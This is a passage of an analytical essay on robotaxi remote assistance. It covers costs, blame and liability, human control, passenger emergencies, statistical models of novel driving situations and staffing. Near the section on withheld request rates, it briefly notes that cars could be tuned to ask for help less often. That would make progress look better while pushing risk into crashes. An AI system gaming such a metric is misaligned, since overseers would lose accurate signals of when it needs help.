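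The saving would be smaller than the share of requests the model handled, since people would be left with the hard ones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests take a person 10 seconds each and the other 10 take two minutes each. The easy requests add up to 15 minutes of work and the hard ones to 20. A model that answered all the easy ones would cut the requests reaching people by 90% but the work people do by only 43%. Improvements to the cars' own software may have the same effect if they remove the easy requests first, which is another reason to doubt that a tenfold fall in requests would bring a tenfold fall in staff.

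A fast model would also change which questions get answered. At present, a car often works out the answer while it waits for a person. A model that replied within a second would answer before the car did, so cars would receive more outside advice than they do now, some of it wrong and much of it unnecessary. Waymo could avoid this by delaying the model's reply by a few seconds so that the car has time to resolve the question alone.

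There is little public evidence that any robotaxi company works this way. All seven companies described human assistants to Markey, and none mentioned a model that answers before a human does. Waymo's blackout marker has a similar effect for one kind of question, because it gives many cars the context they need without a separate reply to each. But it supplies a fact about a region and doesn't judge individual scenes.

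In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha and colleagues at Stanford proposed a two-stage system for robots such as drones and cars. A quick check compares what the robot observes with its normal experience. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model chooses among several fallback plans. Until it chooses, the robot makes only movements that keep those plans possible. This partly helps a robot that confidently misreads a scene, because the check doesn't depend on the robot being uncertain. It would probably help less with a scene made of familiar parts, like the man resting his hand on a stop sign.

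In February 2026, Koopman wrote that companies seem to think their remote assistants will "evaporate any month now", and that they had been wrong about this a year earlier too. His criticism of the forecasts is fair, but a model that answers first could save money without replacing everyone. It is harder to answer his argument that the important question is whether the car and its remote help are acceptably safe in combination, because that question remains if the help comes from a model.

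The cost calculation so far leaves out the cost of wrong answers. Suppose a model cut the cost of remote help from 9 cents a mile to 1 cent. A single additional crash costing the company $1 million would cancel the saving on 12.5 million miles, a distance Waymo's fleet was driving about every three weeks in February.

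## The view that someone must answer for the machine

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drove for years without crashing or requesting human advice about a street. Its owner would not need staff on call to help with driving, yet many people would still want someone there. Some want a person to blame if the car does harm. Others want a person who understands the car and can redirect it, or one who answers when a passenger or a firefighter calls. Some also complain that the public never agreed to share its streets with unaccountable machines.

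These demands often appear together, but different people could meet them. For example, the remote assistant on duty during a 3 a.m. crash may deserve none of the blame, which could belong to an engineer who was off duty.

### Somebody to blame

The worry about blame takes its usual name from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who had control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is. Matthias argues that this division fails for a machine that learns as it works, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.

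One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't tell it to drive there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and injures a small child while running around the flat. Matthias says there is a responsibility gap in such cases, because nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

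Robotaxis fit the description less well than the rover. A company normally retrains its cars' software centrally and chooses when to release it, as Waymo did with its school bus update. It can test each version first, so it can't claim that a car learned to drive badly on its own. But nobody can predict everything a large neural network will do, so part of the gap remains.

Putting a person on call is an obvious way to ensure that there is always someone to hold responsible. Matthias considers something similar for software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. He points out that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines. He also thinks that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or acts too fast for them. His principle that blame requires control therefore counts against putting a person on call, because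 an assistant who had no control wouldn't deserve the blame either.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may get the blame for a machine's failure even when they could barely influence it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

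One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots took control and stalled the aircraft. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

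Another example is the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. In 2023, after Elish wrote, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She bore some of the blame because she had been looking down instead of at the road, but she was the only person convicted, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

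A remote assistant has less control than the pilots, who had a full set of controls, or the Uber driver, who had a brake pedal. The assistant can only make a suggestion, which the car may reject. Koopman imagines a badly paid, badly trained worker abroad who tells a robotaxi that the shape on a crossing is only a shadow. The car goes ahead and kills a pedestrian. In Oklahoma, where the law treats the automated system as the driver, he thinks nobody would be responsible. Making the assistant liable could close that gap, but Koopman strongly advises against it because companies would then have a strong incentive to let an employee take the blame.

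Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest worker. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. Elish notes that journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

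Survey findings on blame are also mixed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews studies in which people blamed humans who had little chance to intervene. Some blamed the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the harm. In another study, participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. Remote assistants may be somewhat protected from blame because they are out of sight, at least until the company explains that the car was following their advice.

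An assistant would deserve the blame only if they had real influence over what happened. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations. The experiment examined how responsible they felt when support software restricted which of six actions they could take, especially when the software was wrong. The paper recommends that designers give overseers the knowledge and causal power that responsibility requires. For a car in traffic, the assistant would have to watch continuously and be able to brake in time, as a safety driver does, but with a worse view.

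### Suing the company instead

A victim can get money for hospital bills without a remote operator to blame, because product liability already makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. It works poorly for everyday collisions, though, because the victim may have to hire experts to find a design defect in very complicated software, while someone hit by a human driver who ran a red light only has to show that the light was red.

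Widen, a law professor, and Koopman want a claim against a robotaxi to be as simple as one against a human driver. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". A court would ask whether the car had driven negligently, just as it would with a person at the wheel. If it had, the manufacturer would pay. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, they set the standard as the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

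Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, explains that this standard compares the car with a reasonable driver. That is stricter than a comparison with an average driver, since average drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. The manufacturer of a car that crashed less often than people do could still lose a case if the car did something no careful driver would do. But the manufacturer wouldn't be liable for every crash. If a child ran into the road too late for any careful driver to stop, the family would have no negligence claim. In other cases, the company could still argue that the victim was partly at fault.

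Koopman's proposal also covers bad remote advice. In his view, a car that accepts bad advice has made its own mistake, so the manufacturer should be liable. His Oklahoma pedestrian could then sue the manufacturer, and the remote assistant would have less to fear. This seems right, since the manufacturer writes the software, trains the assistants and sets their pay, and could improve all three.

Opponents consider special liability rules unnecessary. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* says that dozens of states have allowed automated vehicles while keeping their existing liability rules. Either side's system could work without anybody on call, but both need a defendant with money. A small operator might go bankrupt after one terrible crash, so compulsory insurance would matter more to its victims than the number of people in its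 call centre.

Compensation doesn't settle the moral question. A bereaved family may want somebody to admit that they did wrong, and an insurer's payment isn't an admission. Companies can sometimes be guilty of crimes. Cruise paid a criminal fine after it gave the federal regulator a report that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But the fine punished what people at Cruise did after the crash, not the car's driving. A manager who released software despite knowing it had a dangerous fault would also deserve blame, and investigators could identify that manager from the company's records even if no remote operator had been on shift.

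### Understanding and redirecting the machine

The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners wanted people, not computers, to make decisions about killing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what such control requires, and applied their answer to self-driving cars as well. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects the machine without really controlling it.

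They set two conditions. One, which they call tracking, is that the machine must respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. They describe an image classifier that failed this condition even though it never confused wolves with huskies. It was detecting snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A perfect driving record could hide the same sort of fault, so it doesn't refute the argument about control. For example, a car might stop for every school bus because it had learned to stop for large yellow vehicles, and then drive past the first bus of another colour.

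Their other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in the machine's design or use be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This person may have acted long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. An engineer who approves bad software on Monday can likewise be responsible for a crash on Friday.

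Neither condition calls for remote staff. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control need not be close in time or place. On their account, a car can be under human control because it obeys the traffic laws a society has chosen and some of its unwritten customs. The layout of the road can also help, such as when a city gives cyclists separate lanes because cars can't deal with them safely.

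Adding a person can even weaken control. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The tracing condition fails because nobody both understands the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use. A robotaxi company could easily repeat this mistake if its engineers trust the assistants to catch the car's errors while the assistants trust the car to reject their own.

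The weakness of control by design is that designers can't foresee every reason to change course. A reader who commented on Koopman's essay gave the example of a car that enters a street where people are rioting. The car may drive flawlessly and stop safely in front of the crowd, but by then the passenger is surrounded. Somebody who had heard about the riot should have diverted the car earlier. This is a good reason to have a person who can redirect cars on the road, and a single dispatcher could close the street to the whole fleet. If the police sent a warning, a live feed might redirect the cars without a dispatcher.

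### Asleep on the back seat

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on his way home from a birthday party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door, almost an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers and then called 911. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (July 2026) shows that this happens often enough that emergency crews in Austin call such passengers "sleepers".

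Austin had 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Officials at a public meeting in the city put San Francisco's total at 250 for 2025. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reported that Cruise's staff had called 911 three times within a couple of months for unresponsive riders, while the company was still running trials in San Francisco. Better driving software did not prevent this, because the number of riders who fall asleep depends on how many people ride and how tired or drunk they are.

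Passengers need help in other ways too. In December 2025 a woman on her way to a San Francisco hospital gave birth in a Waymo. The car detected "unusual activity", and an assistant called her and then contacted 911. Neuman (2026) reported in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that the company disabled a car and alerted the police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Deciding whether to do that takes judgement about teenagers, privacy and danger rather than about driving.

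Emergency crews need someone to talk to as well. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, said in the July report that firefighters have to guess how to immobilise a robotaxi, open its doors and reach its remote staff. He wants one standard approach because crews can't research each company's vehicle during a four-minute drive to an emergency. Waymo keeps its Event Response Team, which deals with emergency services, entirely in the United States.

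This work requires very few people. Even if each of San Francisco's 250 sleepers had taken up an hour of an assistant's time, the total would be 250 hours a year, or about 3% of the hours at one desk staffed day and night. Assistants also spend time on passengers who wake up when spoken to, and who never appear in the emergency figures. Still, a company that wanted only to be reachable could manage with a much smaller staff than Waymo has.

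It is less certain that the staff must be human. The AI models of 2026 can speak to a passenger, look at the cabin camera and call 911. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to place an automatic emergency call after a serious crash. A good AI agent might answer a fire crew faster than a busy call centre would. It would have less of an advantage with requests nobody had planned for, or when a frightened passenger wanted to speak to a human. A person should probably stay available for those cases, at least until emergency crews have some experience with AI agents.

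Neither a remote worker nor an AI model can shake a sleeping passenger awake, as a taxi driver can. At present, city crews do this instead. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says in the July report that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving, and that companies have less incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes it on. SFist's *As Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026) reports that San Francisco's police also often have to help with stalled robotaxis.

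Companies already pay gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open, so they could also pay someone nearby to knock on the window. In Austin, that might have saved the emergency services about 96 trips. It would also have delayed help for the three or so passengers who needed a hospital, unless the remote assistant could identify them on camera.

### Machines that answer to nobody

In May 2026 a woman who posts as Emily got stuck behind two stationary Waymos at a traffic light. She filmed herself sitting through ten green lights before she called 911. Motor1 (2026) reported that the video, whose caption began "Who can I yell at", had more than 4.3 million views. Emily was not a passenger, so she had no call button, and she had never agreed to any company's terms of service.

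The argument from consent is that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers bear some of the risk and nuisance of robotaxis whether or not they ever ride in one. Fewer crashes don't fully answer this objection. Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle can reduce harm overall and still be unacceptable if it shifts risk onto vulnerable people, for example by protecting its passengers but hitting more pedestrians.

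In *What California regulators want from Waymo*, Nusca (2026) reports the company's own safety figures through June. Over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect robots to be "magnitudes safer" than humans. He thinks companies would earn more trust if they were open about their cars' limits, including their reliance on remote staff.

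Remote staff may make the cars work better, but they can hardly have won public consent for the cars so far, because few people knew the staff existed. Senator Markey's office (2026) describes the staff as largely unknown to the public before its investigation began in February 2026.

The best reply is that pedestrians don't individually consent to human drivers either. Societies accept such risks through legislatures and regulators, which can set conditions and withdraw permission. California used this power when it barred Waymo from its freeways despite the company's crash figures. The state held Waymo accountable for its cars without any help from the company's remote assistants. This system has its own faults, and testimony at a California State Senate hearing criticised the division of oversight between one agency for testing and deployment and another for commercial rides. The remedy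 is a better regulator, which hiring more call-centre staff would not provide.

But a regulator would not have helped Emily at the traffic light. She needed a phone number for someone who could get the cars moving. Her complaint therefore supports the same kind of help as the case of the sleeping passengers does, but extended to people who are not customers.

### Who would have to be on call

If the aim is compensation, a defendant who can pay damages is enough, and the company would not need remote assistants. Moral blame and meaningful control also require engineers and managers who understand the cars and know they will have to answer for them, though they can mostly do this during office hours. Public consent requires a regulator with the power to stop the fleet.

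Passengers, emergency crews and people stuck in traffic have the best case for being able to reach a person at any hour. That person must also have some authority over the car involved, such as the power to unlock it, stop it or send it away, because an apology alone would not solve the problem.

A person would have to supervise the car continuously, with enough time to intervene, if a human had to approve each dangerous decision before the car acted on it, or if there had to be someone on shift who could fairly be blamed for each crash. A company that provided this supervision would be paying for a driver again.

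## How fast requests for help can fall

A company that leaves its cars unsupervised will staff its call centre mainly according to how often the cars need help. Some requests come from situations that no car in the fleet has met before, and fairly simple probability theory shows how quickly such situations can become rarer. Koopman thinks the tail of rare situations may be too heavy for any practical amount of driving to cover, while the companies expect requests to keep falling. The theory can't settle this dispute, but it shows that much of the disagreement is about the size of one number.

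### The chance of meeting something new

Suppose that each kind of unusual situation has a fixed chance of occurring in any mile. A mattress in the road might have a chance of one in 100,000, and a loose horse one in 50 million. Suppose also that once any car has encountered a kind of situation, the whole fleet can handle it. The novelty rate after n miles is then the sum of the per-mile chances of all the kinds the fleet has not yet encountered.

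If a kind has chance p per mile, the chance that it stays away for one mile is 1 − p, and the chance that it stays away for n miles in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. As long as it stays away, it adds p to the novelty rate. Adding up all the kinds gives the expected novelty rate:

$$\text{novelty rate after } n \text{ miles} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

If a kind of situation occurs once in a million miles on average, a fleet has a 37% chance of not having met it after a million miles, and a less than 1% chance after five million. Common kinds therefore soon stop adding much to the rate at which the fleet meets new kinds. After n miles, the kinds that each add most to that rate are those that occur about once in n miles, so the new situations a fleet meets tend to be rarer kinds the further it drives. The rate falls quickly only if the number of kinds doesn't keep growing at each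 rarer level.

Nobody knows the chances in the formula, especially for kinds of situation that nobody has seen. The codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance of meeting a new kind without knowing those chances. Their method, now called the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by n. If a fleet has driven 10 million miles and met 50 kinds exactly once, the next mile has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of bringing a new kind.

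If the miles in the fleet's log are shuffled into random order, the last mile brings something new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log. Every mile is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of miles. The next mile the fleet drives is in almost the same position as the last one in the shuffled log, so the same ratio estimates the chance that it brings something new. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, prove that when the tail is heavy, the ratio of the estimate to the true rate approaches one as the sample grows.

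After Koopman's billion miles of testing, the estimate would differ sharply between his two scenarios. With only 100 kinds of surprise, almost certainly none would have appeared exactly once, so the estimated rate of new surprises would be zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would have appeared exactly once, giving a rate of nearly one per million miles, only slightly lower than at the start.

### How the tail sets the pace

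In a common model for cases between those two worlds, the number of kinds seen grows in proportion to $n^a$, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is close to 0, the fleet soon meets few new kinds, and if it is close to 1, almost every oddity is the first of its kind. The novelty rate is how fast the number of kinds seen grows, so it falls in proportion to $n^{a-1}$.

The table shows what happens when a fleet's total mileage grows a hundredfold. The third column assumes that annual mileage also grows a hundredfold, as it does when a fleet expands by the same percentage every year.

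| a | New situations per mile | New situations per year | Growth in total miles needed to cut the rate per mile tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25 times fewer | 4 times as many | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10 times fewer | 10 times as many | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 4 times fewer | 25 times as many | 2,200-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.6 times fewer | 63 times as many | 10-billion-fold |

In every row, each car meets fewer new situations while the fleet as a whole meets more. Suppose Waymo's 70 assistants in February 2026 had dealt only with new situations, and its mileage and fleet then grew a hundredfold, to 300,000 cars. If a were 0.5, Waymo would need 700 people on duty, or one for every 430 cars. If a were 0.9, it would need about 4,400, or one for every 68. Koopman's claim that new situations keep people in work could then be consistent with the companies' claim that the work grows more slowly than mileage.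 But slower growth alone wouldn't make help cost almost nothing. If a were 0.9, the hundredfold expansion would reduce the number of assistants per car only 1.6-fold, which would hardly change the cost of a ride.

The number of new situations per year rises only while the fleet is expanding fast. Once the fleet drives the same distance every year, that number falls too. By the time the fleet's total mileage has doubled, it is down 29% if a is 0.5 and 7% if a is 0.9.

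Waymo's driverless mileage has recently more than doubled. McNamara gave Senator Markey safety results for the company's first 127 million driverless miles, and by June 2026 its published results covered more than 270 million. In this model, the novelty rate should have fallen by about 31% between those totals if *a* is 0.5, or by 7% if *a* is 0.9. A further hundredfold increase would bring the total to 27 billion miles. Americans drive more than 100 times that distance in a year, but Waymo would need nearly 130 years to cover it at its February pace.

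A company with a well-sorted log could estimate a for itself. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the share of kinds seen exactly once is a good estimate of a in large samples, and use it to forecast how many new kinds a doubled sample would contain. If a fleet has met 10,000 kinds of situation, half of them once, about 4,100 more should appear by the time it has driven twice as far. The forecast rises to about 8,700 if 9,000 of the 10,000 have been met only once.

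Forecasts much further ahead are riskier, because a tail can look heavy at first and then run out. In Koopman's example with 100 kinds of surprise, a fleet would meet about ten surprises in the first 10 million miles, nearly all of them different. The estimate of *a* would be close to 1, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the surprises would continue almost forever.

Small differences in the exponent can decide whether a goal is practical. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) models a failure rate that falls as a power of the miles driven, and calculates how far a fleet must drive to reach a very low target. If the exponent is equivalent to *a* = 0.5, the fleet must drive 4 trillion miles, a little more than a year of all the driving in America. If it is equivalent to *a* = 0.7, the distance is about $10^{21}$ miles, or roughly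 300 million years of that driving. These values are illustrative, not measurements, and they concern failures rather than requests for help, but they show why a general belief in a "heavy tail" is too vague to support a forecast.

### Who decides what counts as a kind

The value of a depends partly on the roads and partly on which situations people count as the same. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare scenes. Automatic filters picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03%. The researchers grouped these scenes under 11 broad headings, such as construction, cyclists and debris. A large fleet would meet something under every heading within days, and if each heading counted as one situation, its novelty rate would then stay at zero.

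The 0.03% figure measures rarity, not novelty. A sofa in the road is still rare the tenth time a fleet meets one, but it is no longer new. Xu and colleagues also measured at only one point in time, so their figure cannot show whether the share of difficult miles shrinks with experience.

Sorting the same driving data into finer categories makes it look much less complete. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) had software sort three-second scenes from drone footage of German motorways. They then simulated how many scenes they would need to be 95% sure of having every known category, plus one imaginary category that makes up one scene in a thousand. They needed about 3,900 scenes with 64 categories and about 35,800 with 253.

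Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect with wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity, such as walking, gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement gave 78, and far more of the data then fell into kinds with few examples. With still finer sorting, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. The researchers got the same 95% from the diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions, and they take this as a sign that the problem is general. But 275 patients would provide few examples of most diagnoses on almost any detailed list, so the result may be due more to the small sample than to heavy tails.

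Their method improves on the basic formula in one way, by estimating how much of the world lies in kinds of situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples, instead of none. A car that needs five examples to learn the right response will request help for longer than one that needs only one.

For remote assistance, it is useful to group situations by the right response, so a red sofa and a blue sofa in the same lane are one kind. Better software can also merge kinds that used to be separate. For example, a car that has learned to avoid sofas can also avoid a wardrobe, even if it has never encountered one. The number of kinds left to learn then falls faster than we would expect from the fleet's mileage alone. This is probably the companies' best reason for optimism, and a count based on fixed categories would not include this effect.

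### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that no new kinds of situation appear. Suppose instead that 50 appear every year, as electric scooters left on pavements once did, and that each kind occurs once in 10 million miles. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year would meet almost all of them within months, and would record about 50 new kinds a year. A fleet ten times as large would meet them sooner but would still record only about 50. The number of new kinds per year would therefore not fall to zero, but if one encounter is enough to learn how to handle each kind, the number per mile can keep falling as the fleet grows.

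Encountering a new kind of situation once is rarely enough to end requests for help with it, because engineers need time to make a fix. If each fix takes three months, about 12 of the year's 50 new kinds of situation are waiting for one at any time. Together they would affect a car about once every 800,000 miles. Only faster fixes or fewer new kinds each year would lower that rate, not a larger fleet. In this example the rate is far too low to matter to a call centre, but if the world changed a thousand times as fast, a car would need help every 800 miles.

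Some fixes also fail, as Waymo's first attempts with school buses did. If only one encounter in ten leads to a fix that works, the fleet learns as if it had driven a tenth as far. With a at 0.5, its cars would run into unsolved situations about three times as often as if every fix worked, and with a at 0.9, about 1.3 times as often. As the miles accumulated, the rate would still fall at the same pace. It would level off if no fix ever worked for some situations, because the cars would keep meeting those equally often however far the fleet drove.

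New cities also add new kinds of situations, and Koopman attributes the recent run of robotaxi incidents to this kind of expansion. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it carried passengers in six American cities. By mid-November it had 13 operating areas and had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo's total mileage overstates its experience in a city it has just entered.

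Expansion can also hide real progress. If cars in a company's old cities send half as many requests per mile as they did a year ago, while cars in its new cities send requests at twice last year's rate and drive a third of the fleet's miles, the fleet's average will be the same as last year despite the improvement in the old cities. Taking its cars off freeways could also have changed Waymo's average, perhaps upwards, because long, quiet stretches of freeway add many miles and few requests.

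The formula differs from a call centre mainly because it covers only new situations, while staff also answer requests about familiar ones. For example, a car may request help to check whether the last passenger left a mess or whether it is the car's turn at a traffic light that is out. More driving won't make these situations less common, so the requests will fall only if the company improves the software that judges them or decides that the cars no longer need to request help.

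Cars also don't ask for help when they confidently misread something strange, so a fleet could meet something new every day without its call centre hearing about it. Engineers could also halve a fleet's requests overnight by lowering the confidence a car needs to proceed alone. The call centre would see the same fall in work as if the cars had learned to drive better, and the difference would show up later, in crashes and blocked roads.

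### The rates that companies keep to themselves

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that none of the seven companies would say how often their vehicles request help. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility replied that its rate changes continually and that companies' figures "aren't comparable". Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

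Waymo gave the longest explanation for withholding the figures. McNamara dismissed the raw number as uninformative and also called the figures trade secrets. McNamara argued that rivals in America and abroad could use them to learn about Waymo's engineering progress, growth plans and customer service, and that a letter to a senator might become public without any legal protection. Waymo offered to keep discussing the subject with Markey's office.

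Most requests never get an answer, which is a reason to publish more numbers. Waymo could report how many requests its cars send, how many a person answers, and how many of the answers change what the car does. Markey had already asked what share of remote sessions changed the car's plan. May Mobility is right that companies count differently, but a regulator could fix that by defining the terms, as regulators already do for crashes.

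A better argument for secrecy is that detailed request rates for each city could show a competitor where Waymo's cars struggle and where it would be cheapest to challenge them. But Waymo could publish each later year's rate as a percentage of its 2022 rate, which would let outsiders check the trend without revealing the actual rates. If requests per mile have fallen as much as McNamara's letter implies, the figures would be good publicity.

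A company judged by its request rate has a reason to make its cars less likely to ask for help, and a car might then guess when it most needs help. This may be the most serious objection, and none of the seven letters raises it. To guard against this incentive, a regulator would have to publish requests alongside crashes, stranded vehicles and cases in which a car should have asked for help and did not.

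Markey's office wants the figures mainly so that the public can judge how autonomous the cars are, and it considers Tesla's failure to disclose them especially troubling because Tesla's staff can take direct control. The request rate alone would be a poor measure of autonomy, because a car that requests confirmation every ten miles but almost never needs it may be more capable than one that requests help every thousand miles and cannot proceed without an answer. But the request rate would be the best measure of how fast the work is shrinking.

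### What California's reports can show

For years the most popular substitute was the number of miles driven between "disengagements". A disengagement happens when the safety driver in a test car takes over because the technology has failed or because of some other concern. California has required companies to count disengagements since 2014. Test cars in the state drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

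That is about as far as Waymo's driverless fleet was driving every two weeks in early 2026. Disengagement reports don't cover such a fleet once it has a permit for public service, and they also leave out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. Disengagements also differ from requests for help. The person in the seat can take over from a car that is about to make a mistake it hasn't detected, while a car that asks for remote help and gets it may never disengage.

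Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo's test cars had averaged 13,219 miles between disengagements, and that companies were already questioning the value of the data. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, put the 2025 figure at 19,234, an improvement of 45% in six years. Waymo's test cars never get the full benefit of improvements to the fleet, because the company moves proven software into public service and uses safety drivers to test less proven software. This helps explain why the figure improved so little while Waymo grew from a small trial to millions of driverless miles a week.

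Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Zoox averaged 60,682 miles between disengagements in 2025, three times as many as Waymo, although Waymo had by far the larger driverless service. Nuro's average dropped from 2,044 miles to 646 in a single year. Its software may have got worse, or the company may have moved to harder streets or told its safety drivers to take over sooner. The department says it doesn't intend the reports for comparing companies. They are most useful for finding out what went wrong in a particular test, since they describe the circumstances of each disengagement.

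California replaced these reports in April 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies must now submit, including hard braking during tests, miles travelled and "immobilizations", when a driverless car gets stuck. The rule on stuck cars is an improvement because it covers vehicles in public service and requires reports every quarter. But the list does not include requests for remote assistance, so the state's figures will omit cases where a car slows down, requests help and drives on once it gets an answer.

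The best public trend so far is how often remote staff help Waymo's stopped cars in California. The rate was 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Waymo's total mileage probably grew by about a fifth between the two quarters. If these stops followed the power law, the rate should have dropped to about 4.5 with a = 0.5, or to 4.8 with a = 0.9. The flat rate is some evidence against a rapid fall, at least for requests that hold up a car. The evidence is weak because two quarters is a short time, Waymo was expanding, and requests resolved while a car is moving could have fallen without changing this rate.

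No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot new situations, or requests for help, against the miles a commercial fleet has driven. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on building driving simulations from dashcam videos, states that the distribution of driving situations has a heavy tail and that each extra hour on the road brings mostly common scenes, so rare ones become more and more expensive to collect. That agrees with Koopman, but the paper assumes this and does not measure it. It also lists failures at roadworks from 2022 to 2026, which shows that the problem has lasted but not whether it has become rarer per mile.

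### Proving that something is rare

The most dangerous situations are hard to measure even for a company with complete data. If a fleet has driven n miles without a certain event happening, the company can use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the event happens less than three times per n miles on average. If the true rate were three per n miles, the fleet would have only about a 5% chance of driving n miles without encountering the event, and at a higher rate that chance would be even smaller.

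A fleet must drive about 300 million miles without an event to show in this way that the event happens less than once per 100 million miles. Roßberg and colleagues found about the same ratio in simulations of traffic scenes. They needed about 300,000 scenes to be 95% sure of having seen any category that makes up one scene in 100,000, whether they had 64 categories or 253.

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take about 17 months to drive 300 million miles. If the event happened once in that time, the distance needed would rise to about 470 million miles. Software updates add a further difficulty, because part of the clean record comes from a version that is no longer on the road. Strictly speaking, the company would have to start again with each release. In practice, engineers carry over some of their confidence from one version to the next, but they have to judge how much, because the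 rule of three can't be used to work that out.

None of this applies to requests for help, because they are so common. Waymo has about 20,000 assisted stops a week. If the stops were independent, chance would rarely move the weekly total by more than about 1.5%. The actual swings are larger, because a single closed road can stop dozens of cars, but a company could still detect a fall of 10% within weeks. Waymo must therefore know quite precisely how fast its requests are falling.

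## What happens when many vehicles need help at once

The load is a better starting point for staffing a call centre than the weekly number of requests, which don't arrive evenly. It is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If cars send 20 requests a minute and each takes an assistant half a minute, the load is 10, so ten assistants are busy on average.

A company that put exactly ten assistants on duty would soon have a long queue. Some assistants would sit idle in quiet minutes, but they couldn't save that time for busy minutes, when a queue would form and nobody would be free to clear it.

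When cars send requests independently of one another, the number of assistants needed at any moment varies around the load, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about the square root of the load. Staffing for two standard deviations above the average gives a simple rule:

$$\text{staff} \approx \text{load} + 2\sqrt{\text{load}}$$

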